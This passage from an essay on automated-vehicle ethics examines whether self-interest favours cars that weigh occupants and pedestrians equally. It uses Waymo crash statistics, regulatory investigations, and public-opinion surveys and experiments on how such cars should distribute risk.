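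These figures do not show the occupant share. A pedestrian is much more likely than an occupant to die in the same collision, so deaths overstate how often people are outside the car. Many road deaths also involve no conflict between a car's occupants and anybody else, such as when a driver dies hitting a tree or a cyclist dies falling on an empty path.

Traffic deaths, unlike travel surveys, show that even a habitual driver may face much of their danger on foot. Suppose a commuter is inside the car in 90% of their conflicts, and each conflict carries 1 unit of risk for the occupant and 10 for the person outside. Over ten conflicts, the commuter faces 9 units of risk in the car and 10 on foot, so more than half of their risk comes from being a pedestrian.

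Even so, the commuter may not gain from a neutral rule. If the rule raised the occupant's risk from 1 to 1.5 and lowered the pedestrian's from 10 to 8, it would add 4.5 units to the commuter's risk in the car and remove only 2 on foot. Whether the commuter gains depends on how much the rule changes each risk, which death counts under human drivers don't measure.

### People who are seldom in a car

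A quarter of Dutch households have no car. DutchNews.nl (2024) quotes the researcher Bastiaanssen as saying that policymakers seem not to realise this, and that people on low incomes and young people who cannot drive are hit particularly hard. The proportion is close to the one in five non-drivers in the earlier voting example, though people in households without a car may still travel in other people's cars. People in these households would probably gain from a neutral rule under almost any assumption about *A* and *B*. But they are a minority, so the self-interest argument has to persuade drivers as well.

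Children have a strong interest in the rule but no say in it. WHO reports that road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. Many children travel by car, so the rule affects them as occupants as well as pedestrians. But they cannot choose the car, and small children judge traffic poorly when they get out of it.

Older people are harder to classify, because some give up driving and walk instead, while others find walking difficult and depend on lifts. In the Netherlands, many have taken up cycling. The number of cyclists killed there rose by 35 in 2025, with a notable increase among men over 70. A sociologist at the statistics office attributed the rise to more people cycling, especially the elderly. At least 41% of the cyclists who died were on electric bicycles. Older people's bodies also tolerate impacts less well, so an older cyclist has more at stake in the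 same conflict than a younger cyclist with identical habits. The older cyclist therefore has a larger *B* and a higher threshold.

City residents probably have lower occupant shares than people in suburbs or villages, because distances are shorter and pedestrians cross more traffic. Companies also run most of their robotaxis (driverless taxis) in cities. So the people who encounter automated cars first are disproportionately those who would gain most from a neutral rule.

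### The safety record of robotaxis

The most detailed record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own researchers compare the number of crashes these cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They include every crash, whoever was at fault.

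| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes with injuries | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crashes with injuries | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crashes with injuries | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Airbag deployments in the company's own car, per million miles | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Occupants have no separate row because the federal reporting form records only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were injured in each vehicle. The nearest substitute is an airbag going off in Waymo's own car, which indicates a crash hard enough to endanger anyone inside. Waymo's cars sometimes travel without anyone in them, which lowers the number of injured occupants, but the airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

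Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The benchmark for injury crashes includes an upward correction because an estimated 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 63 pedestrian crashes for human drivers instead of 93, and the reduction would be 89% instead of 93% for pedestrians and about 80% for cyclists.

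Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with a careful, sober driver. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

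None of this seems to overturn the main finding. Replacing an average human driver with Waymo's software removes most of the danger to pedestrians in these cities, and a different rule for weighing lives would have to increase pedestrian crashes about thirteenfold to bring them back to the level of human drivers. If a rule favouring occupants doubled them, from 7 to 14, there would still be 85% fewer than with human drivers. This somewhat supports Contissa and colleagues' worry that a strict rule could do harm if it kept people driving themselves.

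### Why the record does not identify the rule

Airbag deployments fell by 95% and cyclist crashes by 86%, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars slightly favour their occupants, because chance alone could produce much of the gap. With only 9 cyclist crashes, a standard 95% range for the true reduction runs from roughly 74% to 94%. For pedestrians, the range is about 85% to 97%.

More miles would narrow these ranges, but injury counts still would not show whether a company's cars favour their occupants. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 occupants and 100 people outside the car over some distance. A company with excellent sensors and an occupant-favouring rule might injure 5 occupants and 10 people outside over the same distance. A company with a neutral rule, but sensors that were worse at detecting pedestrians in the dark, could have the same record. The number of injuries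 depends on how well the car detects people, how fast it drives and how often it encounters them, as well as on whose safety its rule favours.

To isolate the rule, researchers would have to run the same software through the same situations with different weights, as Geisslinger and colleagues did in simulation, or the company would have to disclose how its planner scores risk. Researchers could test even software with no explicit weight by checking whether it moves away from a cyclist when there is a truck on the other side.

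Individual crash reports are no easier to interpret. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a stopped Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report, which lists a serious injury. In Dallas in August, a car knocked a man crossing the street into an oncoming Waymo, and he died, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Two Waymo riders reported injuries after a similar crash in Los Angeles, where a driver seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit their car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. None of these reports contains any sign that the software chose between its riders and somebody outside.

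### Official investigations

American regulators have investigated Waymo several times, mostly asking whether its cars are cautious enough. In July 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a 14-month investigation without further action. It had opened the case after 22 reports of unexpected behaviour, including 17 collisions (Reuters, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

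A longer dispute concerns school buses, for which American drivers must generally stop when children are getting on or off. NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2025 after a Waymo drove around a bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update, which it said was complete by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked.

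Software was not always the only cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo requested help from a remote employee, received the answer "No", and drove past a bus whose stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the one directly behind the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The most relevant case for pedestrians happened eleven days later in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area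 of a school* (2026) therefore examines whether the car showed appropriate caution close to a school at drop-off time, which is a stricter test than obeying the posted limit.

No value of *k* would have made a difference in Santa Monica, because the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. With nobody inside to protect, every rule would have the car minimise the danger to people outside. The school bus cases also involved no conflict between the safety of riders and that of people outside, since waiting behind a bus only delays the riders. A law requiring neutral cars would therefore do little to prevent the failures that regulators have pursued. Avoiding them requires cars that recognise a stopped bus and slow down where children may run out.

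### Hiring a car instead of owning one

The Santa Monica collision also shows how quickly an occupant can become a pedestrian, since the girl had been a passenger in a car seconds earlier. Robotaxi riders switch roles on every trip, because they walk to the car, get out at the kerb and often cross the road afterwards. If a robotaxi started to move while a passenger was still stepping out, the person at risk would be both its customer and someone outside the car, so protecting one would mean protecting the other.

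Owners are rarely in danger from their own cars when they walk, but a robotaxi customer who is walking may well encounter cars from the same company. This weakens the prisoner's dilemma between owners, because when a company changes its software, it changes both the cars its customers ride in and the cars they walk among.

How much this matters depends on the company's share of the automated cars in town. In the earlier example, a neutral rule for all cars raised one person's yearly risk by 6 units while riding and lowered it by 16 while walking. Suppose this person always rides with one company, which runs a fraction *f* of the automated cars they meet on foot. If that company alone switches to the neutral rule, their yearly risk changes by

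6 − 16*f*.

Switching to neutral cars would make this customer 10 units safer if the company ran every car in town, but 2 units less safe if it ran a quarter of them. The customer breaks even when the company runs 37.5% of the cars. So a dominant operator's customers could have a selfish reason to want neutral cars, even without a law, while a small operator's customers would not. Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

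Competition would bring the dilemma back. If a second company offered cars that favoured their riders, each customer would be safest using it while everyone else used the neutral one. Hiring removes the temptation to reset one's own car, but it makes it easier to leave a company that treats pedestrians equally. A customer can change companies on a phone in a few seconds, whereas an owner may keep the same car for ten years.

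A robotaxi company also has more to lose from hurting pedestrians than a private owner does. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi rolled another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports a settlement of roughly $10 million and a fine from regulators, who concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Geisslinger and colleagues claim that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour occupants. This is less convincing for a taxi fleet, because one badly handled injury to a pedestrian can threaten the whole business.

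Robotaxis may still weaken the self-interest argument over time by changing how people travel. Someone who gives up a car and occasionally hires a robotaxi will probably walk more, which lowers their occupant share. But a teenager, a poorer city resident or an older person who used to walk or cycle may start taking robotaxis instead, which would give them more of a selfish interest in cars that put the rider first.

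## Surveys of what the public thinks cars should do

In surveys about how cars in general should behave, most respondents want cars to save the larger number of people, and when the numbers are equal, they tend to spare the pedestrians. This gives little support to the objection to neutral cars that the public may want a car to protect its occupants first. It is much less clear that respondents answer this way out of self-interest.

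### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online game that Shariff and others built, is by far the largest survey. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). In each session, players saw 13 accidents and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve in each one. The accidents varied in nine ways, such as how many people would die, how old they were, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

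The researchers measured the effect of age, for example, by subtracting the probability that players spared the older people from the probability that they spared the younger ones, averaged over everything else that varied. The difference was 49 percentage points. Since one side always survives, players must have spared the younger people about three quarters of the time.

Players also spared pedestrians more often than passengers, but Awad and colleagues call this preference weak, and it was among the smallest of the nine. On the same scale, a gap of 10 points would mean sparing pedestrians 55% of the time and passengers 45%. The researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters by their pattern of answers. The clusters differed considerably in how strongly they favoured the young, but the preference for pedestrians was about equally weak in all three.

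Anyone could play, so the players do not represent any country's population. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) notes that most of those who gave their details were under 30, and that men outnumbered women. Awad and colleagues found that none of six characteristics (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) changed any preference by as much as 10 points or reversed its direction. A shift of a few points could still matter to a weak preference, though hardly to one of 49 points. The six characteristics also leave out how much people drive or walk, which a test of self-interest would need.

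### A representative survey in Sweden

*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey that comes closer to measuring what a whole population thinks. Its sample of 1,317 Swedish adults, surveyed in spring 2017, was broadly representative of the country.

In their scenario, a rock falls in front of an automated car while people are on a pedestrian crossing in the other lane. The car can either continue and hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill everyone on the crossing. Each respondent saw up to ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and said how engineers should program the car for each. Respondents made 12,815 choices in total. One group read that the pedestrians were adults crossing lawfully, another that they were crossing on a red light, and a third that they were ten-year-old children.

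| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them | Passengers' lives that equal one further pedestrian's | Passengers needed to outweigh one pedestrian | Passengers needed to outweigh two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing lawfully | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Children | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The figures for adults crossing lawfully look contradictory. If a pedestrian's life counts for 1.05 passengers, two passengers should easily outweigh one pedestrian, yet the average respondent would not have the car swerve for fewer than five. Both figures can be true because the average respondent's answers work like a taxi fare, with a fixed charge and then a price per kilometre. In Habla and colleagues' statistical model, the car should swerve only if

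passengers > 3.33 + 1.05 × pedestrians.

The fixed penalty of 3.33 applies whenever the car swerves towards anyone, and each further pedestrian adds only 1.05. The average respondent therefore values an extra pedestrian and an extra passenger almost equally, but accepts a swerve only when there is a large surplus of passengers.

This average also combines people who answered very differently. When the pedestrians were crossing lawfully, 53% of respondents spared them in every choice, however many passengers died. Another 24% always saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, and 8% always saved the passengers.

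Habla and colleagues suggest several reasons why respondents tended to favour pedestrians. One is self-interest, since respondents may expect to face such a situation more often on foot than in a car. They may also hold the passengers responsible, because nobody would have to die if the car were not on the road. Or they may dislike a car steering into someone. The survey cannot separate these reasons, because sparing the pedestrians always meant continuing straight ahead.

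Dislike of swerving is probably not the whole explanation. The Moral Machine varied whether the car swerved independently of whether the victims were pedestrians, and a weak preference for sparing pedestrians remained. Habla and colleagues also cite a 2008 survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson about which road improvements to fund. Its respondents valued saving a pedestrian more than saving a driver of the same age, even though the choice didn't involve swerving.

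Self-interest cannot explain all of the preference for pedestrians either. When 4.4 passengers count as much as one pedestrian, each passenger's life counts about 0.23 times as much as a pedestrian's. That weighting would suit a selfish person who was inside the car in only 19% of the conflicts they were involved in. More than two thirds of the respondents owned a car and half commuted by car, so it is hard to believe that many of them would be inside the car so rarely.

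If self-interest drove the answers, people who walk more should have been more willing to spare pedestrians. Car ownership and commuting on foot did not predict whether people made harm-minimising choices. This is an indirect test, because minimising harm sometimes means saving the passengers. Habla and colleagues also tested directly whether car commuters gave more weight to passengers and people who walked to work gave more weight to pedestrians. With one exception, they found no significant difference.

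The survey does not refute the self-interest argument, because the researchers told respondents to judge as impartial spectators and not to imagine themselves in the scene. People who followed this instruction would have set their own interests aside, so we cannot infer from the survey what they would choose if they thought about their own risk. The survey is better evidence against the claim that the public wants cars to put occupants first. Even when the pedestrians had crossed on red, only 22% of respondents saved the passengers every time.

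The effect of jaywalking is also hard to explain by self-interest alone, unless respondents were sure they would never cross on red themselves. It fits better with Kauppinen's view that people who create a danger should bear more of it. The fixed penalty for swerving resembles Lawlor's rule against steering towards people in safe places, although no number of passengers could outweigh Lawlor's rule.

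### Britain, Japan and China

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked a question closer to the self-interest argument. They asked which rule all automated cars should follow, and reminded respondents that they might be either occupants or pedestrians. In Britain, 55% of 186 respondents wanted cars to save the greater number, while in Japan 55% of 346 respondents wanted cars always to save the pedestrians.

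Both groups came from websites that pay people for online tasks, so some of the difference may reflect who uses those websites rather than national attitudes. Takaguchi and colleagues mention other possible causes, including a stronger sense of social responsibility in Japan, lower car ownership and recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians. Lower car ownership would fit the self-interest argument, but they did not test any of these explanations.

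The researchers also asked what people would want from their own car, then repeated the question with a young family member in mind.

| Preferred rule for their own car | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Save the occupants, if a young relative often rides in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Save the pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Save the pedestrians, if a young relative often walks near traffic | 50% | 74% |

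Adding one sentence about a relative more than doubled support for protecting occupants in both countries, and in Britain it also doubled support for protecting pedestrians. People care about their families' safety, but the respondents had not carefully worked out how to protect them, because the setting on the family's own car does almost nothing to protect a child who is walking. The questions about relatives came before the question about a rule for all cars and may have influenced the answers to it.

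Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting owners choose would lead to the most sales. At the start, 74% of British respondents and 82% of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy an automated car. If every car had to save its occupants, 47% of British respondents would still buy one, and if every car had to save pedestrians, 60% of Japanese respondents would. But the researchers asked the opening question before describing whom the cars might sacrifice, so some of the drop may come from thinking about those deaths rather than from losing the choice.

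The evidence on how East Asian countries compare is inconsistent. Takaguchi and colleagues say that the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, in which they include Japan and China, favoured pedestrians more strongly than the Western one. Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, report that the preference was about equal in all three clusters. A cluster's average can also hide differences between its countries. Takaguchi and colleagues list a survey of 580 people in China who showed no preference between saving the most lives and saving the occupants. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, describe another Chinese survey, in which 460 people rejected purely selfish and purely harm-minimising cars about equally often and preferred a mixture. These surveys give no sign of the Japanese majority for always putting pedestrians first,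 but the questions differed, so they do not establish that Chinese respondents care less about pedestrians than Japanese respondents do.

### Risks instead of certain deaths

All these scenarios make somebody's death certain, whereas real cars mostly distribute small risks. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports three studies with 1,011 Americans that tested whether this difference changes people's judgments. When a runaway trolley was certain to kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one, 92% of participants wanted to divert it. Support was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, and gradually fell to 49% as that chance rose to 80%.

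Krügel stresses that even then there was no clear majority for leaving the trolley on course. But an even split is reasonable, and is what counting expected deaths would predict. Five people who each have a 20% chance of dying amount to one expected death, the same as the certain death of one person.

Another version used an empty automated car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The highest chance of an accident was 1%, yet the answers were almost the same. People therefore seem to weigh numbers and probabilities roughly in line with the neutral rule. Since nobody was in the car, these studies do not show how people would weigh occupants against those outside.

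A later study used a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Participants used a slider to position an automated car between two other road users, and in some versions they imagined riding in the car themselves. A collision was least likely with the car in the middle, but people moved it away from the vehicle with more passengers. They moved it about as far when they imagined being inside, although leaving the middle raised their own risk.

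Suppose that a car in the middle position has a 10 in a billion chance of hitting each neighbouring car. One neighbour carries five people and the other carries one, and a collision kills everyone in both colliding vehicles, as the study specified. Moving away from the fuller car might change the chances to 7 in a billion for that car and 15 in a billion for the other. The occupant's own risk would rise from 20 to 22 in a billion, while expected deaths would fall from 80 to 72 per billion passes. Participants accepted such trade-offs.

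Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, most participants were willing to accept a higher chance of an accident to make a severe one less likely, and responses hardly differed between countries. Bonnefon and colleagues had found a gap between approving of neutral cars and wanting to ride in them, but this study did not.

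If people behaved this way in real life, neutral cars would meet less resistance than the older surveys suggest. But it is easy to be generous with small risks on a screen, because moving a slider puts nobody in danger. The extra risk is also so small that people may treat it as zero. They might react differently if a rival carmaker advertised that its cars put passengers first.

### Cyclists in everyday traffic

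The German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it. The cyclist's greater fragility could not have been the reason, because every collision in the study was fatal to everyone involved. In the eight-country study, however, cyclists received only the extra consideration their vulnerability called for, as the neutral rule requires. That result gives little support to the view that cyclists deserve additional protection because they endanger others less.

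Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists on automated cars about a more ordinary problem. A car is taking its passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The specialists consistently put safety first but thought that a car could sometimes bend a traffic rule for a good reason. Their views do not represent the public's. The case also does not test whether they would accept more danger to an occupant to protect a cyclist, because the passenger stands to lose only time.

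In 2025, Nazari and Noruzoliaee surveyed 176 potential riders in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio about policies for crashes between autonomous cars and pedestrians. They used a statistical model to estimate how different policies would change people's confidence in the cars and their willingness to ride. San Francisco respondents started out more positive, but a policy of putting pedestrians first reduced both measures. In San Antonio, attitudes were fairly stable and rose modestly, especially when the policy favoured passengers.

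This survey supports the objection from public opinion more than most others do. City residents are among those likely to gain most from protecting people outside cars, yet such a policy made the San Francisco respondents less willing to ride. However, their attitudes became less favourable under every policy in the study, so thinking about crashes may explain some of the decline. Willingness to ride measures how people feel as customers, which can differ from how they would vote on a rule for everyone.

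### Gut reactions and considered opinions

Harris's complaint that cartoons prompt gut reactions applies to most of these surveys. Krügel collects related objections from philosophers. Surveys record which option people pick but not their arguments for it, and most respondents have never ridden in an automated car, so experience may change their minds. Popular preferences can also be morally bad. For example, Moral Machine players were more likely to spare executives than homeless people, a rule few people would defend for software.

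The large effect of mentioning a relative supports the complaint, since people with a settled view on how their car should behave would not change it so easily. Answers about risk were more orderly, with participants responding sensibly to rising chances of survival and giving similar answers about trolleys and road workers. So the public's concern for the number of deaths seems fairly stable, while its views on passengers and pedestrians depend more on how researchers ask.

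Survey answers also depend on the options offered. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a follow-up to the Moral Machine in which about 40% of respondents chose to treat the two groups equally when given that option. Habla and colleagues cite a study by Meder and others in which people generally considered staying in the lane and braking hard a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected losses. This default is close to what Davnall recommends, but respondents cannot choose it in a survey that only asks which of two groups to kill.

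People's opinions would deserve more weight if they had heard the arguments and knew the relevant facts. Neither the Swedish survey nor the one in Britain and Japan gave respondents figures on how much danger they face inside and outside cars, so few could have worked out which rule would make them safest. Researchers could give people an estimate of their own occupant share, let them discuss the rules for a day, and then hold a secret vote on one rule for all cars. If people with low occupant shares voted for neutral cars and people with very high ones voted against them, that would be much better evidence of self-interest than the Swedish tilt towards pedestrians.

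Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily decide the ethics. They study these preferences partly for practical reasons. People who dislike a rule can refuse to buy the cars or to tolerate them on their streets, even if they have given the rule little thought.

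## Experiments that change which place people imagine

Most surveys let respondents decide whose position to imagine. Experimenters can instead ask some participants to imagine riding in the car, some to imagine crossing the road, and some to imagine that they could be doing either. If the self-interest argument describes how people think, participants who imagine one position should favour whoever is in it, and those who consider both should choose a neutral rule. The experiments support the first prediction fairly well. Evidence for the second is mixed and depends on the probability that researchers assign to being in each position.

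### Judging from one place

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the simplest study, 807 Americans recruited online chose whether a car would kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. They were told to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to choose.

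Participants who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32% of the time, compared with 31% for observers and 23% for participants who imagined being the pedestrian. Switching between passenger and pedestrian changed about one answer in ten. About two thirds of the imagined passengers chose to die to save one stranger. Real riders seem unlikely to do this so often, so the answers probably reflect what people think is right more than what they would do.

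Decision time made a larger difference. Participants given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and those given thirty seconds did so 36.5% of the time. The neutral rule treats this case as a tie, so participants with more time came closer to neutrality. However, Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the other, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than the time they had.

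A follow-up reversed the car's path, so that it would kill the passenger unless it changed course. This made no significant difference, which suggests that the preference for saving pedestrians was not just a dislike of swerving. The Swedish survey could not rule out that explanation. Across the first six studies, imagining oneself as the passenger instead of the pedestrian raised the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 55% to 86%. The increase was similar in size in the fifth and sixth studies but not statistically significant.

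How often participants travelled by car made no significant difference in any of the six. This counts somewhat against the self-interest argument, because people's answers changed when they were told to imagine themselves in a particular place but did not vary significantly with their real travel habits. The test is weak, though, because most participants in the first study used cars often, so there were few habitual walkers to compare them with.

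In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) varied the number of people at risk. For their first experiment, they recruited 325 participants, mostly young women, at a German university and through online advertisements. Each participant imagined being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer and judged 16 scenes, with up to 15 seconds for each. The car could either hit an obstacle and kill its one passenger, or hit one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Two of the later experiments varied the number of passengers instead.

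In all four experiments, people tended to protect their own side, even when there were clearly more people on the other. But they were more willing to give up their own life the more people it would save. Whichever place they imagined, most agreed that the car should sacrifice them to save several others.

Participants might have understated their selfishness to look good. In a fifth experiment, Mayer and colleagues used an indirect questioning technique, which keeps researchers from knowing any individual's answer. Answers were no more selfish when people could hide them. This makes it unlikely that people were deliberately posing, though they can still be sincerely wrong about how brave they would be.

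Mayer and colleagues also describe a virtual-reality study by Kallioinen and others, in which some participants stood in the road and saw the car coming towards them. These pedestrians preferred that the car sacrifice its passenger, but passengers and pedestrians agreed that it should save the larger group. Self-interest therefore seems to affect people's answers most when the numbers on each side are close, as they are in most ordinary conflicts between a car and a pedestrian.

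### Choosing without knowing one's place

Psychologists have turned the veil of ignorance, which philosophers use to justify principles, into an exercise that takes a few minutes. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested it on 6,261 people in seven experiments, four of them preregistered (the plans were published in advance). Some participants first said what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. They then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of people who had not done the exercise.

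In the car dilemma, one passenger and nine pedestrians were in danger, and participants judged whether the law should require the car to swerve. They read that they would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if it swerved and a 9 in 10 chance if it stayed on course. The researchers asked them to answer purely out of self-interest.

People predictably chose to swerve on those terms. When they then considered the ordinary question, they were more likely than the comparison group to support a law that saved the greater number. The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma and on a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues report that people were not just repeating their first answer, and that neither thinking about probabilities nor imagining other people's points of view in general could explain the effect.

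So a selfish calculation can change people's minds about what is fair. The participants accepted made-up odds, worked out what those odds implied, and treated the result as a reason even when nobody was asking them to be selfish. This differs somewhat from what the self-interest argument claims, because they did not discover that a neutral rule would make them safer given how they travel.

### Buyers who might be on foot

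Changing which place people imagine might also affect what they want to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of neutral cars more than they wanted to own one. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this was partly because the scenarios put participants only inside the car. Those scenarios left out the time that car owners spend as pedestrians.

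Three experiments each had 300 participants. A car with one passenger was about to hit ten pedestrians and could either stay on course or swerve into a barrier, killing the passenger. Some participants read that they were the passenger. Others read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Two other groups read the same scenarios about a stranger. All participants then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and a car that would stay on course. The second experiment repeated the first with an unnamed stranger instead of one called Sam. The table gives the average amount participants put towards the car that would swerve, which is the neutral choice.

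| Who was in the scenario | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, as passenger | £20,000 | £22,000 |
| The participant, as passenger or pedestrian | £40,000 | £39,200 |
| A stranger, as passenger | £30,300 | £30,700 |
| A stranger, as passenger or pedestrian | £41,400 | £40,400 |

Mentioning that the participant might be a pedestrian roughly doubled the money for the neutral car. In the third experiment, participants rated their willingness to buy each car on a ten-point scale. Those who read that they were the passenger favoured the protective car by about one point, while those who read that they might be either the passenger or a pedestrian favoured the neutral car by almost three. Adding a family member to the scenario did not significantly change these ratings, although Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents had been especially reluctant to buy when a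 relative was in the car.

These effects are large, but self-interest explains them poorly. Real owners on foot are in danger from other people's cars, but the scenario described only one car, which could kill its own buyer in the road. A participant who took that literally had a selfish reason, which no real buyer has, to choose the neutral car.

The result for strangers is also hard to explain by self-interest. Participants put about £10,000 more towards the neutral car when a stranger might be a pedestrian, although the scenario mentioned no danger to the participants themselves. Participants read in both versions that the ten pedestrians could die, but in only one were they prompted to imagine the crash from the road as well as from the car. This may have made them care more about the pedestrians. Participants also had to spend the whole budget, so nobody could refuse to buy either car.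 The experiments therefore show that drawing attention to the pedestrian's place makes neutral cars more attractive, but not that it removes the owner's incentive to choose a protective one.

### Which odds are fair?

In the review *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) criticise the odds that Huang and colleagues used. A participant with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian is much safer if the car swerves, so a cautious egoist and a person who wants to save the most lives give the same answer. The instruction to be selfish makes this problem worse. Martin and colleagues propose even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that neither option is safer for the participant and concern for their own safety cannot explain a preference for the neutral car.

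Let *p* be a participant's chance of being the passenger rather than a pedestrian, and suppose the car will certainly kill either the passenger or all the pedestrians. The participant dies with probability *p* if the car swerves and 1 − *p* if it stays on course, so someone who cares only about surviving should want it to swerve whenever *p* is below one half.

If a person is equally likely to be the car's one occupant or any of ten pedestrians, *p*, their chance of being the occupant, is 1 in 11. If they are equally likely to be in either role, it is 1 in 2. Neither figure describes a real citizen, whose chance depends on how they travel. Suppose that, in crashes with one person on each side, a driver is the occupant 80% of the time, or four times as often as they are the pedestrian. If there are instead ten pedestrians for each occupant and the driver's habits stay the same, the ratio becomes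 4 to 10, and the driver is in the car in only 29% of the crashes that involve them.

| Assumption about the participant | Chance of being the passenger | Chance of dying if the car swerves | Chance of dying if it stays on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the 11 people | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| Driver with an 80% occupant share | 29% | 29% | 71% |
| Equally likely to be in either role | 50% | 50% | 50% |
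| Driver with a 95% occupant share | 66% | 66% | 34% |

With ten lives saved outside the car for each one lost inside, the threshold *B*/(*A* + *B*) from the self-interest argument is 10/11, so the driver breaks even at an occupant share of 91%. Even most habitual drivers would therefore be safer with the neutral rule in such a crash, and the odds that Huang and colleagues chose are less misleading than their critics suggest.

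Equal chances for each person are also fairer if the aim is impartiality. Even odds between the roles give the single passenger as much weight as all ten pedestrians together, which is the same as setting *k* to 10. Even odds are useful for testing motives, because participants who believe the odds are even and still prefer the neutral car must care about something besides their own survival.

We cannot tell whether Martin and colleagues' participants believed this. They were told only that they "could be" the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, with no odds given, so someone might reasonably have assumed that they were probably one of the ten. Their preference for the neutral car may therefore have come from concern for others or from the selfish calculation that the design was supposed to exclude.

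An experiment could separate these motives by keeping the ten pedestrians and changing only the stated odds of being the passenger. Selfish participants would switch to the protective car once their chance of being the passenger rose above one half, while those who wanted to save the most lives would not. The choice of odds matters much less when there is one person on each side, because giving each person an equal chance then also makes the two roles equally likely.

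### Rawls, Harsanyi and a third option

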